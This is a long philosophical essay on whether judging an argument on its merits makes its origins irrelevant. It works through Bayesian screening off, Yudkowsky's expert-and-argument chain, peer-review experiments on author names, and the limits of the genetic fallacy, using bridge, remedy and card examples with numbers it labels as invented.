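# Whether judging an argument on its merits makes its origins irrelevant

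## What the question asks

Whether it matters who made an argument is an old question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. Suppose a local newspaper runs a short piece claiming that the town's road bridge will become unsafe within five years. According to public inspection records, the longest crack in the main girder has grown from 10 to 16 millimetres in the past three years. Steel of that grade fails once a crack reaches 25 millimetres, and at 2 millimetres a year the crack will reach that length in four and a half years. The piece appears under the name of a structural engineer respected throughout the profession. A second newspaper prints the same text under the name of a consultant paid by the ferry company that competes with the bridge. A reader has followed the argument, looked up the crack records and redone the sum. Should she believe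 the second printing less than the first?

"No" has an obvious appeal, since the words are the same and the steel will crack at the same rate whoever writes about it. But most people would also want to know about the ferry company's money before they signed a petition to close the bridge. Samuel Johnson met that second attitude in London in 1784, when a fellow guest said that he ignored the lawyers who pleaded before the House of Commons because they spoke for money. Johnson would not have it. Testimony, he said, is like an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer, while an argument is like an arrow from a crossbow and hits as hard when a child shoots it. (He credited the image to Francis Bacon. It is Robert Boyle's, and it is no worse for the mistake, which is more or less what Johnson was saying.)

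Johnson's comparison depends on separating an argument's content from its origin. Content means the premises, the inferences from them to the conclusion, and the evidence cited. Origin means who produced an argument or belief, by what process and with what motives. In the bridge case, the crack lengths and the failure limit are content, while the engineer's reputation and the consultant's employer are origin. The distinction is less clear than the comparison of the two bows suggests, because arguments often include testimony. If the inspection records were secret, and the only support for the 16-millimetre figure was the consultant's word that he had measured the crack himself, his motives would bear directly on a premise.

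Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, argues for judging arguments by their content in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. In his example, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Their listener, Arthur, thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. Both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out. Yudkowsky argues that Barry now has at most a minor advantage, provided that Arthur knows enough to follow the technicalities. Some advantage may remain because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and because the strength of some steps may rest on intuitions that took the expert thirty years to acquire. Both reservations concern how far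 a real reader's check falls short of an ideal one, and most of the serious disagreement about origins is about that gap.

Peer reviewers, who assess papers for journals and conferences, face something close to the two printings. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) had reviewers assess a single finance paper under different names. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher, had written the paper and were also on the research team. When reviewers saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only Inoua's. The team's conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, starts from Robert Merton's claim that eminent scientists get disproportionate credit for comparable work, and the results fit that claim well.

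The reviewers in the finance experiment knew the name before they gave a verdict. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, studied the reverse order. At a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science, reviewers submitted their reviews without seeing names, then learned who the authors were and could change their scores. The overall score changed in 32 of 451 reviews (7.1%), and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions. The 7.1% probably overstates the effect of seeing the names, because scores also changed in 6 of the 110 reviews (5.5%) whose writers already knew who the authors were, compared with 19 of the 254 (7.5%) whose writers had no idea. The comparison with the finance experiment is limited because the reviewers knew that Shah would analyse their changes, and because people may be slow to revise a verdict once they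 have submitted it.

Neither result settles what the reviewers should have done. A gap of 42 percentage points over the same paper looks hard to defend, but reviewers who recommend rejection weigh novelty and importance as well as whether they believe the conclusion. A reviewer who cannot check every step also has some reason to rely on an author's record. Shah notes that theoretical computer scientists argue for showing authors' names because it helps them decide how far to trust proofs that are hard to verify.

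### Truth, quality and entitlement

The reader of the bridge piece might want to know whether the bridge will become unsafe, whether the piece argues well for that, or whether she is entitled to believe it, given her knowledge and skill. People often confuse these questions, but their answers can differ. The bridge may fail because of a rotten foundation that nobody has inspected, so that the conclusion is true but the argument about cracks deserves no credit. Or the crack may stop growing, despite what three years of measurements suggested, and a reasonable argument will have led to a false conclusion. A reader who believed it would have been wrong but not unreasonable, because evidence sometimes misleads even people who follow it faithfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) treats this distinction as close to a platitude.

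Facts about origin rarely bear directly on truth. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man who says his name is Fritz, and whose listener then learns that he is a pathological liar. This undermines the belief that he is called Fritz, because it removes the support his word gave, but it is no evidence that he is called anything else. If a credible second witness says his name is Leopold, that testimony rebuts the belief, because it supports the opposite. A consultant's pay will normally, at most, undermine belief in the consultant's conclusion. It would be a mistake to conclude from the ferry company's money that the bridge is sound, because losing a reason to think it unsound is not evidence that it is sound.

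Whether someone is entitled to believe an argument's conclusion depends on the reader as well as on the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses the example of a pilot named Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where thin air impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed, and where pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Her argument is as good as before. Many philosophers hold that she should still lose confidence in its conclusion, though someone reading the same gauges on the ground would have no such reason for doubt. Others reply that her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank.

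The altitude reading suggests that Aisha reasoned badly, which ordinary news does not. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives the example of an updated weather forecast, which may oblige someone to lower their confidence in sun tomorrow without suggesting that they reasoned badly yesterday. Information about where an argument came from can be news about the world, such as the fact that a careful engineer is worried, or a warning about how the reader came to be convinced.

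### Credence and the likelihood ratio

"Believe the second printing less" is a claim about degrees, so it helps to use numbers. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an approach with two main requirements. Credences must obey the rules of probability, and when evidence arrives, credences in possibilities that conflict with it must drop to zero while the rest grow in proportion until they sum to 1 again.

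The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Imagine 1,000 bridges like the one in the newspaper, of which 200 will become unsafe within five years. Before she reads anything, the reader's credence that this bridge is among them is 0.2. Suppose that respected engineers issue public warnings about 120 of the 200 bad bridges and about 80 of the 800 sound ones. She now hears that such an engineer has issued a warning, and nothing about his reasons. The 800 bridges without a warning drop out. Of the 200 that remain, 120 are bad, so her credence rises to 0.6. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another:

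P(unsafe | warning) = P(unsafe and warning) / P(warning) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Engineers warn about 60% of bad bridges and 10% of sound ones, so the ratio is 6. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so 1 to 4 becomes 6 to 4, which is again a credence of 0.6. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If consultants on a ferry company's payroll warn about 50% of bad bridges and 40% of sound ones, the ratio is 1.25, and a bare warning from one of them raises her credence only from 0.2 to about 0.24. So an argument's origin can matter a great deal before anyone has examined the argument itself.

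The harder case is when she learns whose name is on the piece only after she has checked its content. Suppose the content takes her credence to 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The old ratio of 6 no longer applies. The engineer's warning was informative largely because engineers tend to warn when they have arguments like this one, and she has already counted the argument. She now needs a new ratio of how often this name appears when the conclusion is true to how often it appears when the conclusion is false, counting only arguments that would have passed the same check. If that ratio is 1, the name changes nothing, and probability theorists say that the content *screens off* the origin. If the consultant's name appears half as often on true conclusions as on false ones, her odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and her credence to about 0.82, which is still far above the 0.2 she began with.

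The arithmetic did not supply the initial 0.2, and Bayesians disagree about where such numbers may come from. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting point, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which usually means spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to. On the subjective view, two careful readers can share all their evidence and still reasonably differ, so a critic may ask where each got their starting point.

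### How origin can keep its weight

Several things can push the second ratio away from 1 even after the reader has checked the argument. She may not have verified every step. For example, she looked up the crack lengths and redid the sum but took the 25-millimetre limit on trust. The author may have left out evidence, such as a repair contract that the council signed last month, which she can't discover by reading the argument carefully. She may be tired, poorly trained or have a stake in the outcome, and so accept an argument that a better reader would reject. She may also have learned her standards from the source. If all she knows about dangerous cracks comes from a handbook that the ferry company wrote, she is judging the consultant's argument by his own side's standards.

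A diligent reader can look up the unverified limit and search for the missing contract. Bad judgement and borrowed standards are harder for her to correct, because she would have to use them to find the fault. In such cases, a fact about origin may be her only sign of a problem.

An optimized persuader, meaning a person or system selected or trained to convince people whether or not the conclusion is true, can exploit all of these weaknesses. It can put the weak step where readers seldom look, choose which evidence to show, play to a particular audience's blind spots, and over time teach that audience to admire the kind of argument it intends to offer. When such a persuader convinces a reader, that is weaker evidence that the conclusion is true, since the persuader would have tried to convince the reader even if it were false.

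The question now arises in debates about artificial intelligence because critics trace arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe to particular intellectual movements, and treat that history as a reason to doubt the arguments. Defenders answer that an argument's origin is irrelevant to whether it is sound, and that critics who dwell on it commit the genetic fallacy, the error of judging whether a claim is true by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth.

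## Screening off and when an argument does it

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the idea of screening off in *The Direction of Time* (1956), while working on how to tell when two events that tend to occur together have a common cause. For instance, a falling barometer and an approaching storm tend to occur together, but anyone who already knows that the air pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains that a cause screens off the correlation between two events when they are uncorrelated given that cause.

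Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, states Reichenbach's definition as two conditions. C screens off B as evidence for A if:

1. B on its own makes A more probable: P(A | B) > P(A)
2. B makes no further difference to someone who has C: P(A | B and C) = P(A | C)

He gives the example of a detective who wants to know whether a suspect committed a crime. Fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt. But if the detective already knows that the suspect was there at the time, the prints add nothing, because they pointed to guilt only by showing presence at the scene. Prints on the murder weapon would still add something, because they show more than presence.

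Weatherson also gives a real case. Someone voted in the American presidential election of 2008 and comes from either Massachusetts or Alabama. Coming from Massachusetts is good evidence of a vote for Barack Obama. According to polls from the time, however, voters who supported abortion rights backed Obama at about the same rate in both states, a little under two to one. So anyone who knows that this voter supported abortion rights can ignore the state. Nobody could have worked that out without the polls. Whether an argument screens off its author is also partly a question of fact, about how authors, arguments and truth go together in a given field, and the answer need not be the same in geology as in advertising. (Weatherson's own target is the thesis that a person's judgment screens off the evidence behind it, which he rejects.)

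### Causal graphs

A causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects, often shows at a glance what screens off what. In the Read the Sequences essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time, and otherwise the pavement is dry.

Night → Sprinkler → Slippery pavement

Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put the chance at 90%, and learning whether it is night should not change that estimate. The time of day affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so it adds no information about the pavement once we know whether the sprinkler is running.

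The direction of the arrows matters. Suppose that a friend rolls two dice and adds them up.

First die → Total ← Second die

Knowing that the first die shows a six doesn't help predict the second. But if the friend reveals that the total is seven, the second must be a one. Knowing a shared effect, such as this total, opens a path in the graph that had been closed, whereas knowing a common cause, such as the air pressure, or the middle of a chain blocks the path through it. The full set of rules for reading such graphs is called d-separation, and Yudkowsky refers readers to two books by Judea Pearl for the details.

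### From truth to argument to expert

The claims of Yudkowsky's geologist and delinquent start 80 percentage points apart in probability when neither has given an argument, and end up nearly level after both present equally good ones. Equal authority does much less to close a gap created by arguments, as Yudkowsky illustrates with another pair, David and Ernie, who each make a surprising claim about physics. David gives a detailed explanation with references, and Ernie gives one that depends on several leaps of faith, so their listener, Arthur, puts David's claim at 90% and Ernie's at 10%. Arthur then learns that the two have the same credentials (perhaps both are clowns), but he still considers David's claim much more likely.

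To account for the difference, Yudkowsky draws a chain:

Truth → Quality of the argument → Expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts tend to come round to good arguments. When Arthur hears only that the geologist believes something, he can reason backwards to the existence of some good argument that he hasn't seen, and from there to the truth of the claim. Once he knows how good the argument is, he no longer needs the geologist's belief as a sign of it:

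P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The backward reasoning needs a defence because evidence does not always pass along a chain. Belief can be evidence of a good argument, and a good argument evidence of truth, without belief being evidence of truth. Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, adapt a counterexample from Branden Fitelson. Someone draws a card from a full pack. Learning that the card is black is evidence that it is the ace of spades, since the chance rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If it is the ace of spades, it must be an ace. Yet black cards are no more likely than red ones to be aces. This is because the colour still matters if the card is *not* the ace of spades. Only one of the remaining 25 black cards is an ace, compared with two of the 26 red ones, and this lower chance of drawing another ace exactly cancels the higher chance of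 drawing the ace of spades.

Eder and Brössel note that support passes along a chain when the middle link screens off one end from the other. Yudkowsky's chain meets this requirement because the expert responds only to the argument's quality, whether high or low. That same feature makes the geologist's word useful to Arthur before he knows the argument and redundant afterwards.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that he had assumed what he set out to show. The commenter wrote that, by rearranging a few words, one could argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence, which is roughly what the commenter took medieval scholastics to have believed. Yudkowsky's best answer to this kind of challenge is in the discussion of his follow-up post, *Hug the Query*. The arrows stand for causes, and one can test a supposed cause by imagining an intervention on it. Giving a theory's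 supporters more prestige would not make the theory true or improve the arguments for it, although it might make those arguments look better to an audience.

This is a good reply to the scholastic, but it doesn't show that the argument always comes between the truth and the expert's belief. Another commenter pointed out that mathematicians are often confident of a result long before they can give even a sketch of a proof. An expert like that may form the belief first and put together the argument later:

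Truth → Expert's belief → Written argument

Here the expert's belief screens off the argument. If the expert collected a list of supporting considerations after forming the belief, the list might have no connection of its own with the truth, and then a reader who knew what the expert believed would learn nothing more from it. A complete proof would still have such a connection for a reader able to follow it.

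Yudkowsky does not claim that his equation holds exactly in practice. He has two reservations, that an argument may omit counterevidence and that some intuitions take decades to train, and each corresponds to a fault in the chain. An expert who knows of counterevidence has a connection to the truth that bypasses the argument. A reader who lacks the intuition to judge a step does not know how good the argument is, and so has not blocked the path. Yudkowsky accepts that a statement about Bayesian probability deserves slightly more credence from E. T. Jaynes, an authority with fifty more years of experience, than the same statement from himself. He adds that he is nevertheless credited with a minor correction to one of Jaynes's books, because algebra outranks authority. He calls the expert's remaining advantage slight, but its size depends on how well the reader can judge the argument.

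### The chain in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 claims, 500 are true, so the reader starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. A good argument exists for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. An expert who responds only to the argument's quality endorses 90% of the claims that have a good argument and 30% of those that do not.

Suppose first that the reader hears only that the expert endorses a claim. Of the 500 true claims, 400 have good arguments, and the expert endorses 360 of those and 30 of the other 100. Of the 500 false claims, 100 have good arguments, and the expert endorses 90 of those and 120 of the other 400. The expert therefore endorses 600 claims, 390 of them true, so the reader's credence in the claim should be 0.65.

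If the reader instead knows for certain that the argument is good, 500 claims remain possible and 400 of them are true, so the probability that the claim is true is 0.80. Adding the expert's endorsement reduces the 500 to 450 and the 400 to 360, which leaves the probability at 0.80. A refusal would leave 50 claims, 40 of them true, which is also 0.80. Among claims with good arguments, the expert turns down one in ten of the true ones and one in ten of the false ones, so the expert's decision gives the reader no further evidence about whether the claim is true.

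At 0.80, the reader still has one chance in five of being wrong. The expert's opinion can't reduce that chance, because the opinion came entirely from an argument whose quality the reader already knows.

### Inspecting an argument

Readers rarely know for certain how good an argument is, because they may misjudge it when they read it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one critic observed that his middle link combines the argument that convinced the expert with the version the expert passes on, although the two always differ a little. The critic added that the reader has a limited ability to judge the version she receives.

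Suppose the reader is exactly as good a judge as the expert, approving of 90% of good arguments and 30% of the rest. Her mistakes are independent of the expert's, so among arguments of equal quality, her verdict doesn't help predict the expert's. If she approves of an argument, her credence in the claim should rise to 0.65, just as it would on the expert's word alone. If the expert then endorses the claim too, it should rise to 0.74. If the expert has read the same argument and refuses to endorse the claim, her credence should fall to 0.38, which is lower than where she started.

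| What the reader has learned | Claims remaining | True claims among them | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| The expert endorses | 600 | 390 | 0.65 |
| The argument is good | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| The argument is good and the expert endorses | 450 | 360 | 0.80 |
| The argument is good and the expert refuses | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Her own inspection is favourable | 600 | 390 | 0.65 |
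| Her inspection is favourable and the expert endorses | 450 | 333 | 0.74 |
| Her inspection is favourable and the expert refuses | 150 | 57 | 0.38 |

The argument's actual quality screens off its source, but the reader has only an impression of that quality, so the expert's opinion can still change her credence in the claim. It does so only by changing how sure she is that the argument is good. After a favourable inspection, she should be 75% sure that it is good. The expert's endorsement raises that figure to 90% and a refusal to endorse lowers it to 30%, and her credence in the claim rises or falls accordingly. However many experts of this kind she consults, her credence can't rise above 0.80, its value if she knew that the argument was good, or fall below 0.20, its value if she knew that it was not.

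A better reader learns less from the expert's verdict, but she still learns more from a refusal to endorse the argument than from an endorsement. If she approved of 99% of good arguments and only 3% of the others, a favourable inspection would bring her confidence to 0.78. The expert's endorsement would then raise it by about one point, while a refusal would lower it by nearly nine, because she would expect a refusal if her approval were one of her rare mistakes. Another commenter on the essay described a high-school student who checks a mathematical proof line by line and finds nothing wrong, after which a mathematician glances at it and says that it is invalid. The student should still hesitate to accept the proof.

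The independence of the two verdicts matters because if the reader and the expert always made the same mistakes, the expert's endorsement would only repeat what she had already found and would leave her at 0.65. Knowing the author's name in advance creates a similar problem. The reviewers in the finance experiment who saw Vernon Smith's name before they judged the paper may have let it influence their verdict. If one of them then raised her confidence again because the author was a Nobel laureate, she would have counted the name twice.

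People disagree about how well readers judge arguments in practice. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that people tend to trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments, and recommended relying on arguments wherever possible. Another participant replied that people sometimes defer too much and sometimes too little, and that he could not see an overall bias. Yudkowsky made an exception for global warming, where he thought there were so many separate observations that a person who tried to check them all would do even worse than one who tried to work out which authorities to trust. Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic, under which the right amount of deference depends on the reader's error rate for the particular argument. That rate is likely to rise with the argument's length.

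### Conditions for full screening

An argument screens off its source completely when the following conditions all hold.

1. The reader knows the argument's quality, in as much detail as the source does. It isn't enough to know that an argument is good if the expert can tell a conclusive argument from a merely respectable one, because the expert's enthusiasm would then still be informative.

2. The source knows nothing relevant beyond the argument. Yudkowsky makes sure of this by having Ernie claim, believably, to have given the best argument he can, with every step and every authority he relied on. One commenter answered that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

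3. Nobody chose what to show the reader in order to convince her. Whether a warning about the bridge gets into print may depend on the state of the bridge and also on how badly the author wants a warning in print. The printed piece is then a shared effect, like the total of the two dice. Once the reader has it in front of her, the author's motives become relevant to the bridge.

4. No other path connects the source with the truth. Sometimes an author affects the thing that the argument is about. If a famous engineer's warning leads the council to replace the girder, the bridge will not become unsafe, whereas an unknown engineer may give the same warning, be just as right about the crack, and see the prediction come true because nobody acted on it.

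A failure of any of these can matter even when the argument is excellent. The reader in the earlier example knows that the argument is good and gives the claim a probability of 0.80. If the expert sometimes knows of a fact that refutes the claim, then among claims with good arguments, the expert might endorse 90% of the true ones but only 60% of the false ones. Endorsement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise the reader's probability from 0.80 to 0.86. Refusal would have a ratio of 0.25 and lower it from 0.80 to 0.50, even though she made no mistake about the argument.

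### Screening, defeat and disqualification

Saying that an author's name no longer matters need not be a criticism of the author. Muñoz (2018) explains why in *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*. Suppose Alice, who is reliable, reports that Bob, who is also reliable, has written to tell her something. Her report is a good reason to believe what Bob wrote. She then produces the letter, and it matches her report. Bob's word now supports the belief by itself, so Alice's report is no longer needed, though the letter has confirmed that she was right. Muñoz calls this disqualification and distinguishes it from defeat, which would require the letter to undermine her report or rebut her claim.

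The same difference applies to the bridge. A reader can stop relying on the engineer's name if she verifies the crack argument herself, or if she finds out that he forged his qualifications. If she later discovers that she misread the inspection records, a real engineer's endorsement would regain its value, but a forger's would not.

Reichenbach's conditions do not separate these cases, because they require only that B make no difference to the probability of A once C is given. A decisive proof that A is false would also meet that requirement, since nothing else could then raise the probability above zero. Muñoz argues that no probabilistic definition could capture disqualification. He imagines two thermometers, one that tracks the weather perfectly and another that copies the first perfectly. Someone who sees only the copy, which reads 100 degrees, can be certain of the temperature, but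 her certainty depends on the copy. If she then sees the original as well, every relevant probability stays at 1, yet she no longer needs the copy. The example requires perfect instruments, because with ordinary ones, seeing the original would also make her more confident.

Muñoz allows for disqualification by degrees, and his exceptions resemble cases where screening off is incomplete. Suppose a reader sees a *Times* report of a news agency's story and then finds the original. The *Times* report may still add something, because the paper's editors may have checked the story in ways that she has not. Alice's report also keeps some of its value if the reader is unsure whether she has read Bob's letter correctly or whether Bob was joking.

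Much stronger evidence can also make weaker evidence unnecessary. In *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky compares the Wright brothers, who were bicycle mechanics, with Lord Kelvin, the greater authority on physics. Someone who can follow the brothers' calculations has much less reason to care who has the higher standing, and someone who watches their aeroplane fly can mostly ignore the calculations too. A commenter asked whether seeing the flight screens off Kelvin's opinion or simply brings the probability so close to 100% that other evidence can't visibly change it. Both probably happen here, though the reader who stayed at 0.80 shows that screening off doesn't require near-certainty. Another commenter asked whether people should trust their eyes less if the Wright brothers had been professional magicians. They should, at least until they had looked for wires, because a magician can make an audience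 see a flight whether or not the machine can fly.

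## The genetic fallacy and its limits

Logic textbooks teach a simpler rule about origins than the arithmetic of screening off, which is that anyone who judges a belief by where it came from commits the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes). Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who described the error in *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934), usually get credit for the name, although Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says only that the term probably arose in the 1920s or 1930s. Cohen and Nagel had a narrower target than today's textbooks. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, quotes them as objecting to the use of the history of a science, an art or a social institution as a substitute for logical analysis.

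Four years later, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach, who went on to define screening off, drew the distinction that philosophers now use to explain the error. He wanted to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology and sociology. A sociologist might report that astronomers build telescopes to watch the stars and that they are often musical, but only the first fact concerns the content of astronomy. Similarly, a mathematician's thinking is vague and skips steps, whereas the published proof puts the steps in order. Reichenbach called the thinking the context of discovery and the proof the context of justification. He assigned only the latter to epistemology, in a passage that Richardson quotes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* (2006).

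The date may help explain why the distinction mattered to him. Ward cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach, an exile from Germany, wanted a theory of science that ruled out any difference between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. The distinction still allows a belief's cause to justify it. A clunking noise may cause a driver to believe that her car needs servicing, and the noise is also her evidence.

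### What is fallacious

Textbooks disagree about what the fallacy covers. Klement found that some apply the name only to rejecting a belief because of its origin, while others include accepting one for that reason. He gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Concluding from her motive that the position is wrong would commit the fallacy. If the same position had cost her campaign donations, people might admire her courage, but concluding from her courage that she was right would also commit the fallacy, because neither origin has any bearing on whether the position is right.

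The history of smoking bans provides a clear case of the genetic fallacy. According to Boudry, in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban. Hitler detested smoking and gave his own money to an institute that studied the hazards of tobacco. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry asked whether they wanted to follow in the Nazis' footsteps. Boudry answers that overwhelming independent evidence shows smoking is harmful, and that we would have discovered this even if the Nazi party had never existed. The industry also left out a respectable part of the history, since German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer.

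### Insensitivity to truth and a tendency towards error

Klement distinguishes unreliable ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking or consulting a toy that answers yes or no at random, from "anti-reliable" ones, which produce false beliefs much more often than true ones. Likelihood ratios show why the difference matters.

Of 1,000 herbal remedies, 300 work, so a woman who knows nothing else about one of them should have a credence of 0.30 that it works. A friend tells her that it does. She assumes that he is reporting a careful trial, of a kind that gives positive results for 80% of the remedies that work and 10% of those that don't. A positive result is therefore 8 times as likely for a remedy that works, and her credence rises to 0.77. She then learns that he actually chose the remedy in a different way.

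| How the friend chose the remedy | Chance of endorsing one that works | Chance of endorsing one that does not | Likelihood ratio | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a careful trial | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.77 |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.30 |
| By preferring what doctors reject | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 0.13 |

The coin toss undermines her belief and returns her to the credence she had before her friend spoke. It does not rebut the belief, because a coin is no more likely to pick a useless remedy than a useful one. The preference for what doctors reject does rebut it, because it makes her friend's recommendation evidence that the remedy doesn't work.

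Undermining is easy to mistake for rebutting when the starting credence is low. After the coin toss, the woman's credence has fallen by 47 percentage points, and she should think that the remedy probably doesn't work. But she should think so because most remedies don't work, and the coin toss is no further evidence against this one.

The same confusion affects one of Klement's examples of an anti-reliable process, trusting an astrologer's very detailed prediction about someone's life. Nearly all such predictions fail, but so would nearly all equally detailed guesses. If the astrologer ignores the truth, the ratio is 1, and the prediction is as improbable after he makes it as it was before. Klement also mentions teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. They do push the ratio below 1, if their parents are usually right.

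Ward and Boudry draw different conclusions from examples about delusions, and both are right because the two claims differ in initial probability. Ward imagines having paranoid schizophrenia and claiming that someone monitors all his daily activities. A listener rejects the claim because of the illness, but Ward points out that the illness may make the claim more likely, because people who care about him might be keeping watch. Boudry imagines a friend with persecutory delusions who says that the CIA has tapped his phone, and thinks that nobody would continue to take the friend seriously after learning of the delusions. In each case the diagnosis removes most of the support that the speaker's word gave the claim. This leaves the probability that the claim had before he made it, which is tiny for a CIA wiretap and much larger for monitoring by worried relatives.

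### From the existence of a belief to its truth

Causal history supports beliefs more easily than it refutes them. In Klement's simplest case, someone believes that the cat is on the mat because it is there. A belief with that cause must be true, but the argument is close to circular, since anyone who knows the cause already knows where the cat is. A more useful argument is that the belief came from a reliable process, such as a person with good eyesight looking at the cat in daylight from a few feet away. Facts rarely cause beliefs that contradict them. For an example, Klement has to imagine elaborate mirrors that make a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it.

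People seldom know exactly where their beliefs came from, so they have to infer it. Klement, writing in 2002, imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will take place in Athens while having no memory of how he learned this. He knows that he rarely forms such beliefs at random. The best explanation of his conviction is that he read it in a newspaper or picked it up in some similar way, and so it is probably true. He calls this self-referential abduction, abduction being another name for inference to the best explanation. It has three steps:

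1. Some person or group believes a claim.
2. The best explanation of their believing it is that the fact itself caused the belief, or that a reliable process produced it.
3. Therefore the claim is probably true.

Much more ambitious arguments have the same form. People agree closely about the objects around them, and the best explanation may be that the objects exist. Some people conclude from widely shared moral intuitions that everyone has access to the same moral truths. Klement endorses neither argument, but he thinks philosophers rely on this kind of reasoning more often than they notice.

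Such an argument is open to a genetic reply because its second step is itself a claim about origins. A critic of the moral argument may answer that culture or evolution would have given people these intuitions anyway. Here, "You only think that because of how you were brought up" addresses a premise, even though it sounds like a textbook fallacy. It can show that the existence of the intuitions is weaker evidence than it seemed, but not that the intuitions are wrong.

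How much the argument weakens depends on how probable the rival explanation is. Klement says that the original argument is unsound if its explanation is not the best one, but a second-best explanation may still have a good chance of being correct. If the woman with the herbal remedy thinks her friend is equally likely to have used the trial or the coin, his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, and her credence should be 0.48. A plausible rival explanation removes only part of a belief's support unless it is established.

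A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) noted that millions of people, some of them very intelligent, believe that the Bible is the word of God. The commenter thought this belief needed an explanation, and that a sceptic without one should worry about being a crank. But after considering human bias as an explanation, the commenter no longer found the appeal to numbers very compelling.

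### When critics misapply the label

Boudry argues that people often apply the label "genetic fallacy" to good reasoning. His example is a séance with a Ouija board, where the participants rest their hands on a glass that moves from letter to letter and spells out messages, although nobody feels that they are pushing it. Tiny unconscious muscle movements push the glass. It is not a fallacy to believe less in the ghosts after learning this, because the messages were the evidence for the ghosts, and the muscle movements would have produced the same messages if there were no ghosts.

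Boudry extends the point to religion. Some researchers think that human brains evolved to detect other agents too readily, because overlooking an enemy was more dangerous than a false alarm, and that belief in gods is a by-product. Boudry calls such a process "off-track", the philosopher Guy Kahane's term for a process that does not respond to the truth of the beliefs it produces. He accepts that the psychology would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible evidence for God, but he thinks that there is none and that the same psychology explains the intuitions believers rely on.

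Boudry is right that undermining a belief in this way is no fallacy. But he also writes that the research explains why belief in God is compelling "despite its falsity", and the research cannot establish that the belief is false. A commenter similarly objected that it is legitimate to consider bias when weighing probabilities, but that "God doesn't exist because of psychological origins" remains bad reasoning. Believers can also dispute Boudry's premise that they lack independent evidence, or offer a rival explanation for their belief. Boudry himself mentions Calvin's view that God gave people a special faculty for sensing the divine.

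Ward reaches a similar position by separating two uses of genealogical critique, the criticism of a belief through its history. The ambitious use tries to prove the belief false, which requires a premise that is usually false. In one of his examples, a childhood head injury causes a man named Jason to believe that the cube root of 27 is 3. To refute Jason from this history, a critic would have to assume that head injuries cause only false beliefs, but that assumption is wrong because Jason's belief is true.

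In the modest use, a critic examines the premises of the argument a person would give if asked, and tries to show that at least one is false or that nobody yet has a good reason to accept it. Ward stresses that such criticism is "local, not global", and so must proceed case by case. Even if it succeeds against one person's argument, someone else may have a sound argument for the same conclusion. If the suspect premise turns out to be true, the criticism has at least led people to check it.

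*History and the Critique of Social Concepts* holds that many genealogical arguments commit the genetic fallacy, and that history is better for criticising the concepts people use than for showing that their claims are false.

### Thin evidence and discredited sources

Yudkowsky asks how a belief's origins could be irrelevant when its causes determine how reliable it is. People trusted the moves recommended by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because they understood how the program searched, even though they could not check the search themselves. He answers by distinguishing a belief's original cause from all the evidence now known for and against it. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since confirmed it so thoroughly that it would be just as credible if it had come from random computer images or a fraudulent medium. When there is no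 such clear-cut evidence, he thinks people should consider origins, trusting experts more than laypeople and distrusting anyone with a suspicious motive who offers only their own authority.

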